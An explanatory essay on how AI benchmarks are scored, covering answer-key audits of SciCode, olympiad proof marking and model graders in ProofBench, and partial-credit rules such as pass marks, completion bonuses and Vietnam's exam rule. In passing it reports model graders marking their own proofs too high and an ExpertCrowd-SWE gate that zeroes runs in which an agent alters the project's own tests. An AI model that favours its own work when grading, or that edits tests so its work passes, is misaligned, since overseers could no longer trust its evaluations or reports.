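| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2% | 17.2% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |

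The share of problems with every part solved rose by 53 to 70 points. The share of parts solved across the whole test rose by 29 to 40 points, so those scores had also been far too low. With partial credit, a wrong answer key affects only the score for its own part, but more than half the parts had a defect that could reject correct work. Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, notes that its SciCode figure is the share of subproblems passed, so the strongest models seemed stuck near 60% even on the more forgiving score.

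The corrections also changed the rankings. Seed 2.1 Pro went from first to sixth on whole problems, and Kimi K3 from first to tenth on parts. Most of these results come from single runs, and one problem is worth 1.6 points, so the small leads on the original test may have been chance. Some differences became clearer, with GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview growing from two problems to eight.

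Longer, clearer prompts might make the problems easier, but Hu and colleagues say they added only what a well-posed problem needs. They also re-marked the models' answers to the original prompts using the corrected tests, which raised GPT-5.5's count from 160 to 200 parts and from 13 to 25 whole problems. New answers to the corrected prompts brought the counts to 273 and 58. Better marking therefore accounts for about a third of this model's gain in parts, and for 20% to 27% in the other three models with a full comparison. The rest comes from clearer prompts and some chance variation between runs.

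I doubt that stating which of two valid signs the answer key expects would make a problem scientifically easier. Other additions are harder for outsiders to judge, and Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves. Artificial Analysis dropped SciCode from its main index in October 2026.

### Auditing an answer key

The easiest check is to run every reference solution through its own tests, using the software that will mark the systems. SciCode users had reported reference solutions that failed, and Hu and colleagues later found five parts where the same reference code gives different values under newer software. In another problem, the shared code loaded a plotting component that the older set-up lacked, so every part failed whatever the model wrote. Hu and colleagues now mark each program under both an older and a newer set-up and accept it if it passes under either, which recovered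 seven to nine parts for each of the four models they examined.

The next step is to run several strong models from different developers and inspect the parts that all of them fail. If their answers agree with one another but not with the key, the key may well be wrong. Failed parts in otherwise solved problems are also worth checking early, because each one makes the whole problem count as unsolved. A shared failure doesn't prove that the key is wrong, though. One SciCode problem explicitly asks for a non-standard version of an equation, and without the background text, three leading models all used the textbook version instead.

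Hu and colleagues judged that 150 of the 192 defects that cause correct work to be rejected could be detected only with knowledge of the physics or mathematics. A specialist therefore has to rework the suspect parts from the prompt, without looking at the key. The specialist should write down every choice the prompt leaves open, such as a sign, a unit, a boundary, or whether counting starts at 0 or 1.

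Specifications probably often leave choices open in other programming tests too. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied programs that passed the visible tests of two general coding benchmarks and failed the hidden ones. Model reviewers from three families missed the fault in 57 of 110 cases. Two model raters later judged that the specification didn't settle the result the hidden tests expected in 44 of those 57. Their judgments are weaker evidence than an expert's reading, and one of the raters was the agent that had run the study.

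An audit of failures alone will mainly find answer keys that are too strict, so correcting them will raise scores. Some passes need checking too. Hu and colleagues tightened eight lenient tests, including one whose symmetrical input could let a flawed program pass. Checking every part in a random sample, whatever the models scored, also gives an estimate of the keys' error rate. If a specialist finds no wrong key in 300 randomly chosen parts, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Even at 1%, a system that answered every part correctly would get full credit on only about 90% of ten-part problems if the errors fell at random.

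Corrections can introduce new faults. In the SciCode audit, a second expert tried to refute each fix, and the team logged the old text, the new text and the reason for every change. One correction forced the team to redesign the tests for six later parts. The evaluator can re-mark saved answers with little effort if only the answer key has changed. A changed prompt requires new model runs, and the new scores belong to a new version of the test.

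## Marking written solutions and proofs

Graders can't mark a proof with an answer key alone. When the task is to prove that some polynomial has a nonreal root, every solver ends at the same statement, so the marks have to come from the argument. When the task is to find all numbers with some property, graders can check the answer, but the solver also has to show that no other number qualifies. A person or a model therefore has to read the solution, usually with a *marking scheme*, which is a set of written instructions for how many points each achievement earns.

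### The 0 to 7 scale

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, sets six proof problems worth 7 points each, and most other olympiads use the same scale. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025), by a coach of American contestants who has marked at the IMO, explains how to write marking schemes for this scale. Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs* lists what the marks usually mean.

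| Points | Typical solution |
|---|---|
| 7 | A complete proof |
| 6 | A complete proof with a tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake away from the central idea |
| 3 or 4 | Rare: half of some two-part problems, or a solution that stops inexplicably close to the end |
| 2 | Lots of genuine progress |
| 1 | Some significant progress |
| 0 | Special cases, routine work, pages of writing that lead nowhere |

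American graders first decide whether the solution has all the main ideas. If it does, they start from 7 and deduct points for slips. If it doesn't, they start from 0 and add points for progress, rarely more than 2. A nearly complete proof therefore scores much higher than a promising start. The same step can also be worth different amounts at each end of the scale. A solver may lose one point for omitting the easy first case of an induction from an otherwise complete proof, but get nothing for writing only that case.

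Chen wants a contestant's total to be roughly seven times the number of problems solved. Otherwise someone who solves nothing could collect enough small marks to overtake someone who solves a problem, and the ranking would depend on how generous each marking scheme was. The main objection is that strict marking discourages students with low scores. Developers of language models have a similar problem, because a model that progresses from no idea to half a proof may gain only a point or two. An average mark on this scale still gives some partial credit while staying fairly close to the share of problems solved completely.

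The IMO itself gives more credit for unfinished work. Coordinators from the host country agree on each mark with the leader of the student's team. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark, but when a piece is missing, coordinators need a standard answer for how big the gap is and how much credit remains. Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, notes that the coordinators have to write the marking scheme before they see any student's work.

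### A short problem and its marks

One of the schemes Chen reproduces is for a 2021 American olympiad problem that asks for all integers n ≥ 1 such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n positive divisors. For example, n = 6 works because 2⁶ − 1 = 63 has the six divisors 1, 3, 7, 9, 21 and 63. The full answer is 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32. One proof runs as follows.

1. Write n as 2ᵏ × m with m odd, and split 2ⁿ − 1 into the k + 1 factors (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᵐ + 1)(2²ᵐ + 1)…, no two of which share a prime.
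2. The numbers of divisors of these factors multiply to n. If all k + 1 of them were even, 2ᵏ⁺¹ would divide n, which is impossible because m is odd. So some factor has an odd number of divisors, and only perfect squares do.
3. For r ≥ 1, 2ʳ − 1 is a square only when r = 1, and 2ʳ + 1 only when r = 3. So m is 1 or 3.
4. Check the two remaining families. The powers of 2 work up to 32 and then fail, because 2³² + 1 is not prime. Among the numbers 3 × 2ᵏ, only 6 works.

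| What the solver hands in | Points |
|---|---|
| The correct list without a proof | 0 |
| Step 1 only | 0 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 3 |
| A proof that is right except for claiming that every power of 2 works | 6 |
| A complete proof | 7 |

An unfinished solution gets only the value of its highest-scoring item, and a finished one loses only its largest deduction. If the four steps were instead parts with equal credit, a solver who stopped after step 3 would get 75% instead of 43% (3/7), and a solver who wrote down only the factorization would get 25% instead of nothing.

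Contests try not to give marks for just naming a theorem or restating the problem. Chen advises giving a point for applying a theorem and drawing a conclusion, not for mentioning it. A 2026 marking scheme from the IMC, a contest for university students, gives 0 marks out of 10 for only naming Dirichlet's or Kronecker's theorem, but 2 for completely solving the case where all the given points have rational coordinates. In a British example from the UKMT, solvers must prove that two lengths are equal. They earn nothing for restating this as the equality of a triangle's two base angles, but 2 marks for showing that it is equivalent to two lines being parallel.

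### ProofBench

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofBench to test how well models can mark proofs. It uses 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Three models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem, giving 435 solutions, and experts marked each one from 0 to 7.

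Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes from each problem and its reference solutions. Based on Chen's advice, the prompt specified separate lists of achievements that earn points, trivial remarks that earn none, and deductions. Ma and colleagues chose the model and prompt over two rounds, in which two experts rated draft schemes from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert's). In the second round, both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes a 2 or a 3. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset reasonable and of high quality.

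The experts' most serious complaint was that many schemes gave partial credit for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, with no proof and no sign of why it mattered. The schemes also tended to follow the official solution step by step. For one problem about finding the best possible bound, the model's scheme spread the points over the steps of the official proof, whereas Chen's own scheme awarded them according to how strong a bound the contestant proved. A solver who proved a weaker bound by another route would get some points under Chen's scheme but perhaps none under the model's. Some schemes also deducted points for small calculation errors, against the instructions in the prompt.

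The experts made these comments during development, and Ma and colleagues used them to revise the prompt. One of the finished schemes, for a 2025 problem about polynomials, gives no credit for "merely stating theorems". It awards 1 point for simplifying the problem, 2 for showing that two related polynomials lack the same power of x, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct. These points are added together, so a solver who proves everything except the last claim can get 5. An American olympiad grader would probably regard that claim as a main idea and give the same solution about 2. ProofBench uses the olympiad's scale, but a 5 on ProofBench may mean a less complete proof than a 5 in the contest.

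Five experts with olympiad or Putnam experience marked the solutions. They treated the schemes as a guide and gave credit for valid alternative methods. For 41% of the solutions, more than one expert gave a mark, and their marks differed by at most one point in 87.5% of these cases. They settled larger disagreements by discussion and had to agree exactly on whether a proof deserved 0 or 7. The experts could choose to see a model's assessment before deciding, so they might have agreed less without it.

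Most of the proofs were poor. Ma and colleagues report a mean score of 2.38 points and a median of 1, and even the best model scored 6 or 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems.

### Are model graders too generous?

Ma and colleagues then had models mark the proofs, with and without help, and compared the models' marks with the experts'. In the table, the error is the average distance from the experts' mark, and the bias is the average amount by which the model's mark is higher.

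| Grader | Error, no help | Bias, no help | Error, with marking scheme | Bias, with marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | +0.92 | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | +1.03 | 1.02 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | +1.50 | 1.14 | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | +2.58 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | +2.61 | 1.83 | +1.00 |

Without a marking scheme, every grader marked too high, the weaker ones by more than two points out of seven. A scheme removed most of this bias in the stronger models, but Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest grader tried, still marked more than three points too high. A reference solution alone helped less than a scheme.

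The extra points went mainly to bad proofs. Without help, o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many, but it gave proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points less than it did with help. An unaided grader therefore makes weak and strong systems look more alike. On one Putnam problem, o3 without help called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7, but with the reference solution and the marking scheme it found that a central inequality fails and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the aided and unaided marks differed most and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

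The best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both the reference solution and the scheme, and takes the median mark. Its average error was 0.93, and 77.7% of its marks were within a point of the experts'. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the experts' median mark was 1, so a grader that gave every proof 1 point would be within a point of the experts on at least half of the dataset. ProofGrader marked 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low, so it shows no overall tendency to mark generously, but individual marks can still be badly off.

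ProofGrader's agreement with the experts also depends on using their marking scheme. When Gemini wrote a fresh scheme from the same prompt, the error of a single o3 run rose from 0.96 to 1.16. The error also depends on which proofs are marked. On a set of proofs by two small models, where about 70% of the proofs deserved 0, ProofGrader's error was 0.43, because hopeless proofs are easy to mark. An error measured on one set of solutions may therefore be too low for a stronger system whose proofs are nearly right.

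Models may also favor their own work. Even with the marking scheme and the reference solution, Gemini marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high but gave o3's proofs about the right marks. DeepSeek-R1 also marked its own proofs too high, while o3 marked its own slightly too low. A test that compares several models should probably not use one of them as the only marker.

These graders are already useful for choosing among attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used different graders to pick the best proof for each problem. The proofs picked by a grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48 points, while those picked by ProofGrader averaged 4.14. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

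### Human-marked results at the 2025 olympiad

Human graders produced the best-known AI olympiad scores. Scientific American reported that an experimental OpenAI system took the 2025 IMO under the students' time limits, without tools or the internet. Three former medalists marked its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's system also scored 35. OpenAI's system solved five of the six problems, and full marks on those five account for all 35 points, so it earned no partial credit on the sixth, like System A in the running example.

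The three models in ProofBench attempted the same six problems. The experts gave o3 an average of 1.0 point per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 0.3, for totals of about 6, 9 and 2 points out of 42. Gemini's 9 points could come from one solved problem and a little progress on others, or from partial marks on several problems with none solved. The average doesn't distinguish between these, so a report on olympiad results should give the mark for each problem.

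### When the answer and the reasoning disagree

Checking only the final answer can give a solution too much or too little credit, as the problem about 2ⁿ − 1 shows. A solver who tries every n up to 100 finds the right list and would be marked correct against an answer key. Under the marking scheme, this solution earns 0 because testing these values doesn't prove the result for larger n. Another solver gives a complete proof but forgets to list n = 1. This list would be marked wrong against the answer key, but the omission loses no points under the scheme, and other mistakes in the list lose only one.

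Graders that read the reasoning sometimes deduct too much for a wrong conclusion. In a solution to another Putnam problem, DeepSeek-R1 analyzed several cases correctly and then wrote a final expression that contradicted its analysis. The experts thought the work deserved partial credit, but ProofGrader penalized the flaw twice, first by withholding the points for the affected steps and then by deducting more for a major error. This double penalty can reduce such a solution's score to 0.

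A sound derivation with a wrong final answer is better evidence that the system can solve another problem of the same kind than a lucky guess is.

### Marking steps and stopping at the first error

Suppose a solution has five steps and only the second is wrong. Step-by-step marking, the familiar k/n rule, gives it 80%. First-error marking counts only the steps before the first mistake, so the solution earns 20%. For a solution with n steps whose first error is at step t:

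first-error score = (t − 1)/n

First-error marking suits a proof in which every step relies on the one before, because nothing after a false claim has been proved. It works poorly when a model abandons a wrong attempt and starts again. On one problem from an Asian-Pacific olympiad, DeepSeek-R1 began with wrong equations, started again and then gave a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument in such cases, whereas a strict first-error rule would give almost no marks. ProofGrader tended to make the same mistake and give marks near zero, even though it wasn't told to follow such a rule. The rule works better if the solver has to submit a clean final version.

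A different weakness of step-by-step marking is that the weight of an error depends on how finely the solution is divided, which is decided by the solver rather than the test designer. A fatal error loses 20% of the marks in a five-step solution, but only 5% if the solver spells out the routine work and reaches 20 steps.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, tried a compromise on 150 problems. Experts listed 2 to 10 necessary claims for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro then compared each step of a model's solution with this list and marked each step valid or invalid. The score is the share of valid steps on a scale of 10, minus two penalties. The first is largest when the first error comes early, and the second applies if the solution is much longer or shorter than the reference. A combined score weights this result at 70% and the final answer at 30%.

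Across 14 models, the combined score averaged 4.36 and the highest was 5.14, while the highest score for final answers alone was 5.8. Zheng and colleagues conclude that final answers can make reasoning look more robust than it is. This is probably true, but the headline comparison is between the best answer score and the average combined score. The best scores differ by only 0.66 points, and part of that gap may come from the length penalty, which a model can incur without making a mistake.

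The step marks are uncertain too. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the candidate judges, had a correlation of 0.64 with human annotations, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Zheng and colleagues also used Gemini's marks to train a smaller model that marks steps when no list of claims is available. This model may repeat some of Gemini's mistakes. The researchers found that penalties like theirs can improve agreement for both methods, which is some evidence that people weigh early errors more heavily.

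ProofBench included a related test, in which the grader listed a proof's errors and decided whether it was correct before giving a mark out of 7. This reduced the average marking error of a mid-sized model, o4-mini, from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Looking for errors first seems to help graders that would otherwise miss them, while a stronger grader may do better by judging the whole proof at once.

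### Solved problems and progress in research

Research problems have no reference solution, and few people may be able to judge an attempt. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the attempts' correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids much of this difficulty. The computer checks every step, and if it accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms. No grader has to decide whether a gap is serious, and fluent writing can't hide an error. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because a careless definition can turn a hard question into an easy one. That takes far less reading than the proof would. For an OpenAI release of August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical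 results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

Lean can verify a proof of a special case, but it doesn't determine how much partial credit that proof should earn on the original problem.

This matters for the manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as new results from an internal model and doesn't separate solved problems from the rest. News coverage also combined the two. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported 372 results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on open problems". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) give the breakdown in *On mass-produced math*. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages, and the last row is the remainder.

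| Outcome | Share of the 372 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 63% | 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% | 100 |
| Other progress | 10% | 37 |

By October 10, 42% had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Olympiad graders usually give no marks for a special case unless the method leads to the full solution or the case covers a large part of the problem. Mathematicians value partial results much more, and some of those in the release are major theorems. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its center line. The model proved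 that none lies to the right of 7/8, which by symmetry rules out a quarter of the strip. Before this, mathematicians could exclude only a thin sliver that keeps narrowing along the strip. No marking scheme could score this result as a fraction of the full hypothesis. The Lean statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, so it is easy to check that it expresses the intended result.

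The breakdown also changes the success rate. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues count 372 as solved, or about 9%. That figure includes the special cases and other partial results. The rate is about 6% if only full solutions count.

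## Turning the part marks into one score for the problem

A *credit rule* turns the part marks into one score for the problem, and the test result is the average of these scores. Proportional credit gives the part score, and all-or-nothing credit gives the all-solved rate. The table applies these two rules and four others to Systems A and B.

| Credit rule | Score for k of n parts | System A | System B |
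|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 if k = n, otherwise 0 | 70% | 0% |
| Proportional | k/n | 70% | 70% |
| Weighted (here 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) | Sum of the weights of the correct parts | 70% | 54% to 86% |
| Pass mark (here 70%) | 1 if k/n reaches the pass mark, otherwise 0 | 70% | 80% |
| Completion bonus | ½ × k/n, plus ½ if k = n | 70% | 35% |
| Convex (for n = 4) | 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 1.00 for k = 0 to 4 | 70% | 45% |

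System A scores 70% under all six rules because it never solves a problem partially, and every rule gives 1 for a complete solution and 0 for an empty one. System B can score far below A or clearly above it, depending on the rule. Its weighted score is 54% if it always misses the last parts and 86% if it always misses the first. The choice between these rules should depend on how much an incomplete solution is worth to the person who receives it.

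### All-or-nothing, for whole problems or groups of parts

All-or-nothing credit suits work that is useless until finished, or work where finding the missing piece takes as much effort as starting again. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks for agents, grades each task against a list of true-or-false criteria and passes it only if every criterion is met. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of senior software engineering work, requires an attempt to satisfy every criterion labeled "crux" or "critical", but a missed minor criterion never blocks a pass. This keeps a minor flaw from failing a useful solution, provided the designers labeled the criteria well.

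Programming olympiads let a program earn points for some groups of tests and not others, but they score each group strictly. Under the 2026 contest rules of the IOI, the international olympiad for school students, each task's 100 points are divided among subtasks, each with its own tests. A program's score for a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in it, so one failed test can lose all the subtask's points. The task score is the sum of the subtask scores. BOI, the Baltic olympiad, also gives points for a subtask only if the program passes every test in it.

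Giving credit for a group of tests only when a program passes all of them reflects how useful the program is. Subtasks often cover easier versions of the task, such as small inputs, and a program that always works on small inputs has some use, but one that passes nine of ten tests of the same kind is wrong. Grouping the tests also removes most of the credit that a program could earn on APPS by always printing YES.

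The IOI also keeps a contestant's best score for each subtask across all submissions. In an example from its rules, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another earns 0 and 40, so the contestant gets 70, although each program earned only 40. This rule is reasonable for ranking people who are allowed 50 submissions per task, but an AI benchmark that copied it could give full marks to a system that never wrote a complete solution.

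### Proportional and weighted credit

Proportional credit makes sense when each part is useful without the others, as with four unrelated questions about a text, or when someone else can easily supply the missing parts. Parts that are worth more to the user can be given more weight, though splitting a part can change the weights unintentionally, as happened with the set-up steps in the office task.

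A weighted sum lets a system make up for a serious failure with many small successes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with blockers and gates. Each of its 100 software tasks has weighted criteria, some of which the task writer can mark as blockers. If a run fails a blocker, its score can't exceed a cap, such as 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have gates, which are conditions that carry no weight but reduce the score to zero if the run fails them, such as a rule against altering the project's own tests. With a cap of 0.60, a run whose criteria add up to 0.90 gets 0.90 if it passes every blocker and gate, 0.60 if it fails only a blocker, and 0 if it fails a gate.

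Of 3,495 runs, 274 lost credit to a cap and 80 failed a gate. Together, the caps and gates lowered the average score of Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, by 3.7 points and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 1.1 points. Strong models lose more because their runs usually earn more credit before the caps and gates are applied.

Zeroing the score makes sense when a violation makes the rest of the work worthless or harmful, but it is harder to justify for ordinary mistakes. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit PowerPoint slides, rejected an earlier benchmark's rule that a 0 on any critical item reduces the whole group's score to 0. Under that rule, an agent that added the required circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place would get no credit for the circle. *PPT-Eval* still gives critical items special importance, but it gives proportional credit for the others.

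### Pass marks

A pass mark suits problems where a mostly correct solution is good enough, whichever parts are missing. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets open-ended research problems, each with a 10-point marking scheme, and counts 7 or more points as a success. GPT-5.2 scored 25%, meaning that 25% of its solutions earned at least 7 points, though each of these may still lack up to 3.

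The height of the pass mark can matter more than the system being tested. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, had agents do 77 everyday tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products. A judge model scored each component of the result from 1 to 5. A task passes if the weighted score reaches 85% and no component scores below 3. Huang and colleagues recalculated the pass rate over 1,463 runs with other pass marks:

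| Pass mark | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass | 53.9% | 44.1% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 7.4% |

The ranking of the 19 configurations changed much less. For pass marks from 75% to 90%, its rank correlation with the ranking at 85% was at least 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. An evaluator can therefore trust the order more than the percentages. Dropping the minimum of 3 per component would have let only five more runs pass.

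Using a pass mark can also change how systems rank. GPT-6 Sol running in the Qwen Code software ranked 17th of 19 by average score but eighth by pass rate, as one would expect of a system like A, with many good results and many very poor ones.

When a problem has few parts, a small change in the pass mark has either no effect or a very large one. With four equal parts, any pass mark above 75% is equivalent to all-or-nothing scoring. Lowering the pass mark from 76% to 75% would raise System B's score from 0% to 80%.

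### A bonus for finishing

In Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, agents work at a simulated software company, and half the credit for each of 175 tasks is proportional and half depends on finishing:

score = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns three quarters of the points gets 37.5%, and one that earns them all gets 100%. This suits a user who can save some time by taking over unfinished work but values a finished task much more. The equal split between points earned and full completion is a judgment, and a user who values unfinished work differently would need a different split.

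The best of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Solving the formula for the proportional half gives 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3, so the agent earned about 48% of the points per task on average. Reading 39.3% as the part score would underestimate it by nine percentage points. The Inspect Evals adaptation, *The Agent Company*, avoids this problem by reporting pass or fail and the share of checkpoints as separate results.

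### When a wrong answer is worse than none

The rules so far treat a wrong part and a missing part alike, but a user may not. In a question that asks which of several statements about a microscope image are true, leaving out a true one gives the researcher less information, while including a false one may mislead them. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several credit rules for such questions. Its "Standard Partial Credit" gives the share of right options that the model selected, but zero if the model selected any wrong one. Its main score, SIP-F1, is more lenient towards wrong options. It gives 1 for an exact answer and otherwise 0.6 times a version of F1 in which each wrong option counts six times.

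The table shows the scores for a question with options A to D, of which A and B are right.

| Model selects | Exact match | Ordinary F1 | Standard Partial Credit | SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.24 |
| All four | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.15 |

Ordinary F1 gives a model that selects everything the same score as one that selects a single right option. Both alternatives correct this. Xiao and colleagues chose the constants in SIP-F1 so that any answer with a wrong option would score below the most cautious correct answer, which selects only one right option. This holds in the example but not for every question. If three options are right, selecting one of them scores 0.30, and so does selecting all three plus a wrong one. With four right options, the answer that includes a wrong one scores higher, 0.34 to 0.24.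 Under Standard Partial Credit, an answer with a wrong option always scores below the most cautious correct answer.

The published SIP-F1 results also don't fit the formula. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 79.3% of answers exactly, and every other answer can earn at most 0.6, so its average can't exceed 0.793 + 0.207 × 0.6 = 0.917, but Xiao and colleagues report 0.936. This quick check is worth doing for any unusual credit rule.

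### ARC-AGI-3: later levels and fewer actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small games without instructions, each divided into levels that the player must beat in order. Its credit rule combines weights with a measure of efficiency. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, if a typical human needs h actions for a level and the system needs a, then:

level score = (h/a)², but at most 1.15

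game score = Σ (level number × level score) / Σ (level number)

An unbeaten level scores zero, and the game score can't exceed the beaten levels' share of the total weight. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so a system that beats only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap on level scores before squaring, which would allow 132% for a level, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.

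The early levels count least because they are introductory and a player may beat them by chance. Squaring penalizes wasted actions more heavily, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

As a result, a system that completes a game can score lower than one that doesn't. If System C beats all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a human, it gets 25%. If System D beats the first three in the same number of actions as a human and then gets stuck, it gets 6/15, or 40%. This is defensible for a test whose designers define intelligence as learning new skills efficiently, but someone who only wants the game finished would prefer System C.

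The reference for human performance has changed too. It used to be the second-best player on each level, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under those rules, one unlucky early choice could dominate a score, and someone who easily beat the reference on every level but one still couldn't reach 100%. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. Scores rose by only about half a percentage point, but anyone comparing scores across the change still needs to state which version applies.

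### Vietnam's examination rule

A convex credit rule gives more for each additional correct part than for the one before. Vietnam adopted one in 2025 for its national school-leaving exam, which more than a million candidates took that year. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven of the exam's subjects. In ten of them, the exam includes four questions with four true-or-false statements each, and these questions are worth 4 of the 10 points.

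| Statements right | Official points | Proportional points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The fourth correct statement is worth as much as the other three together. This rule suits a user who gets some value from progress but can't rely on an answer until all of it is right. It also suits true-or-false statements, because getting two of four right is no better than guessing.

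Nguyen and colleagues collected 632 questions from 21 official papers and gave them, one at a time and in Vietnamese, to eight models. They marked the answers by the official rules and calculated how much less the models earned per true-or-false question than they would have with proportional credit.

| Model | Statements right | Official points per question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
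| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6% | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

Less accurate models usually have larger shortfalls, but Claude Sonnet 5 had a larger one than Qwen3.5-27B despite judging more statements correctly. This can happen because the official score also depends on how the mistakes are distributed across questions. Sonnet 5 got 6.5% of statements wrong, or about 0.26 per question. If no question contained more than one mistake, the model would lose 0.50 points for each and average about 0.87 per question. If the mistakes came in fours, it would lose a whole point for each group, or 0.25 per mistake, and average about 0.93. The same accuracy can therefore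 produce any score in roughly that range.

In the 2026 biology paper, for example, Nguyen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B with a fixed answer string that marks the statements in every question as true, true, false, false. Both got 11 of the 16 statements right.

| | Statements right in each question | Official points | Proportional points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.75 | 2.75 |
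| Fixed string | 2, 4, 1, 4 | 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 2.35 | 2.75 |

The string did not depend on the questions, and it won because it happened to match two answer keys completely. With only four questions, a convex rule can reward luck as well as complete knowledge.

Nguyen and colleagues also converted scores into ranks, using the ministry's published distribution of candidates' marks. On the 2025 history paper, Qwen3.5-27B would be at the 90th percentile of 481,293 candidates with proportional credit, but the official rule places it at the 77th. The higher rank is inflated because the candidates' marks already include the losses that proportional credit spares the model. The drop is also atypical of the model's results. Its average shortfall would lower its score by only 0.17 points over four questions, so it probably lost more than that in history.

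Nguyen and colleagues present the official Vietnamese rule as a correction to inflated benchmark scores, which is true in comparison with proportional credit. But the rule gives every one of these models a higher score than counting only fully correct questions would.

### Guessing floors

A *guessing floor* is the average score of a system that guesses every part. If a problem has n parts, each guess is right with probability p, and the guesses are independent, then a rule that gives f(k) for k correct parts has the floor

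Σ C(n,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × f(k), summed over k = 0 to n

Four coin flips have 16 equally likely outcomes. One outcome has no statement right, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has all four. Under the Vietnamese rule, the average is

(1 × 0 + 4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00) / 16 = 4.90/16 = 0.30625

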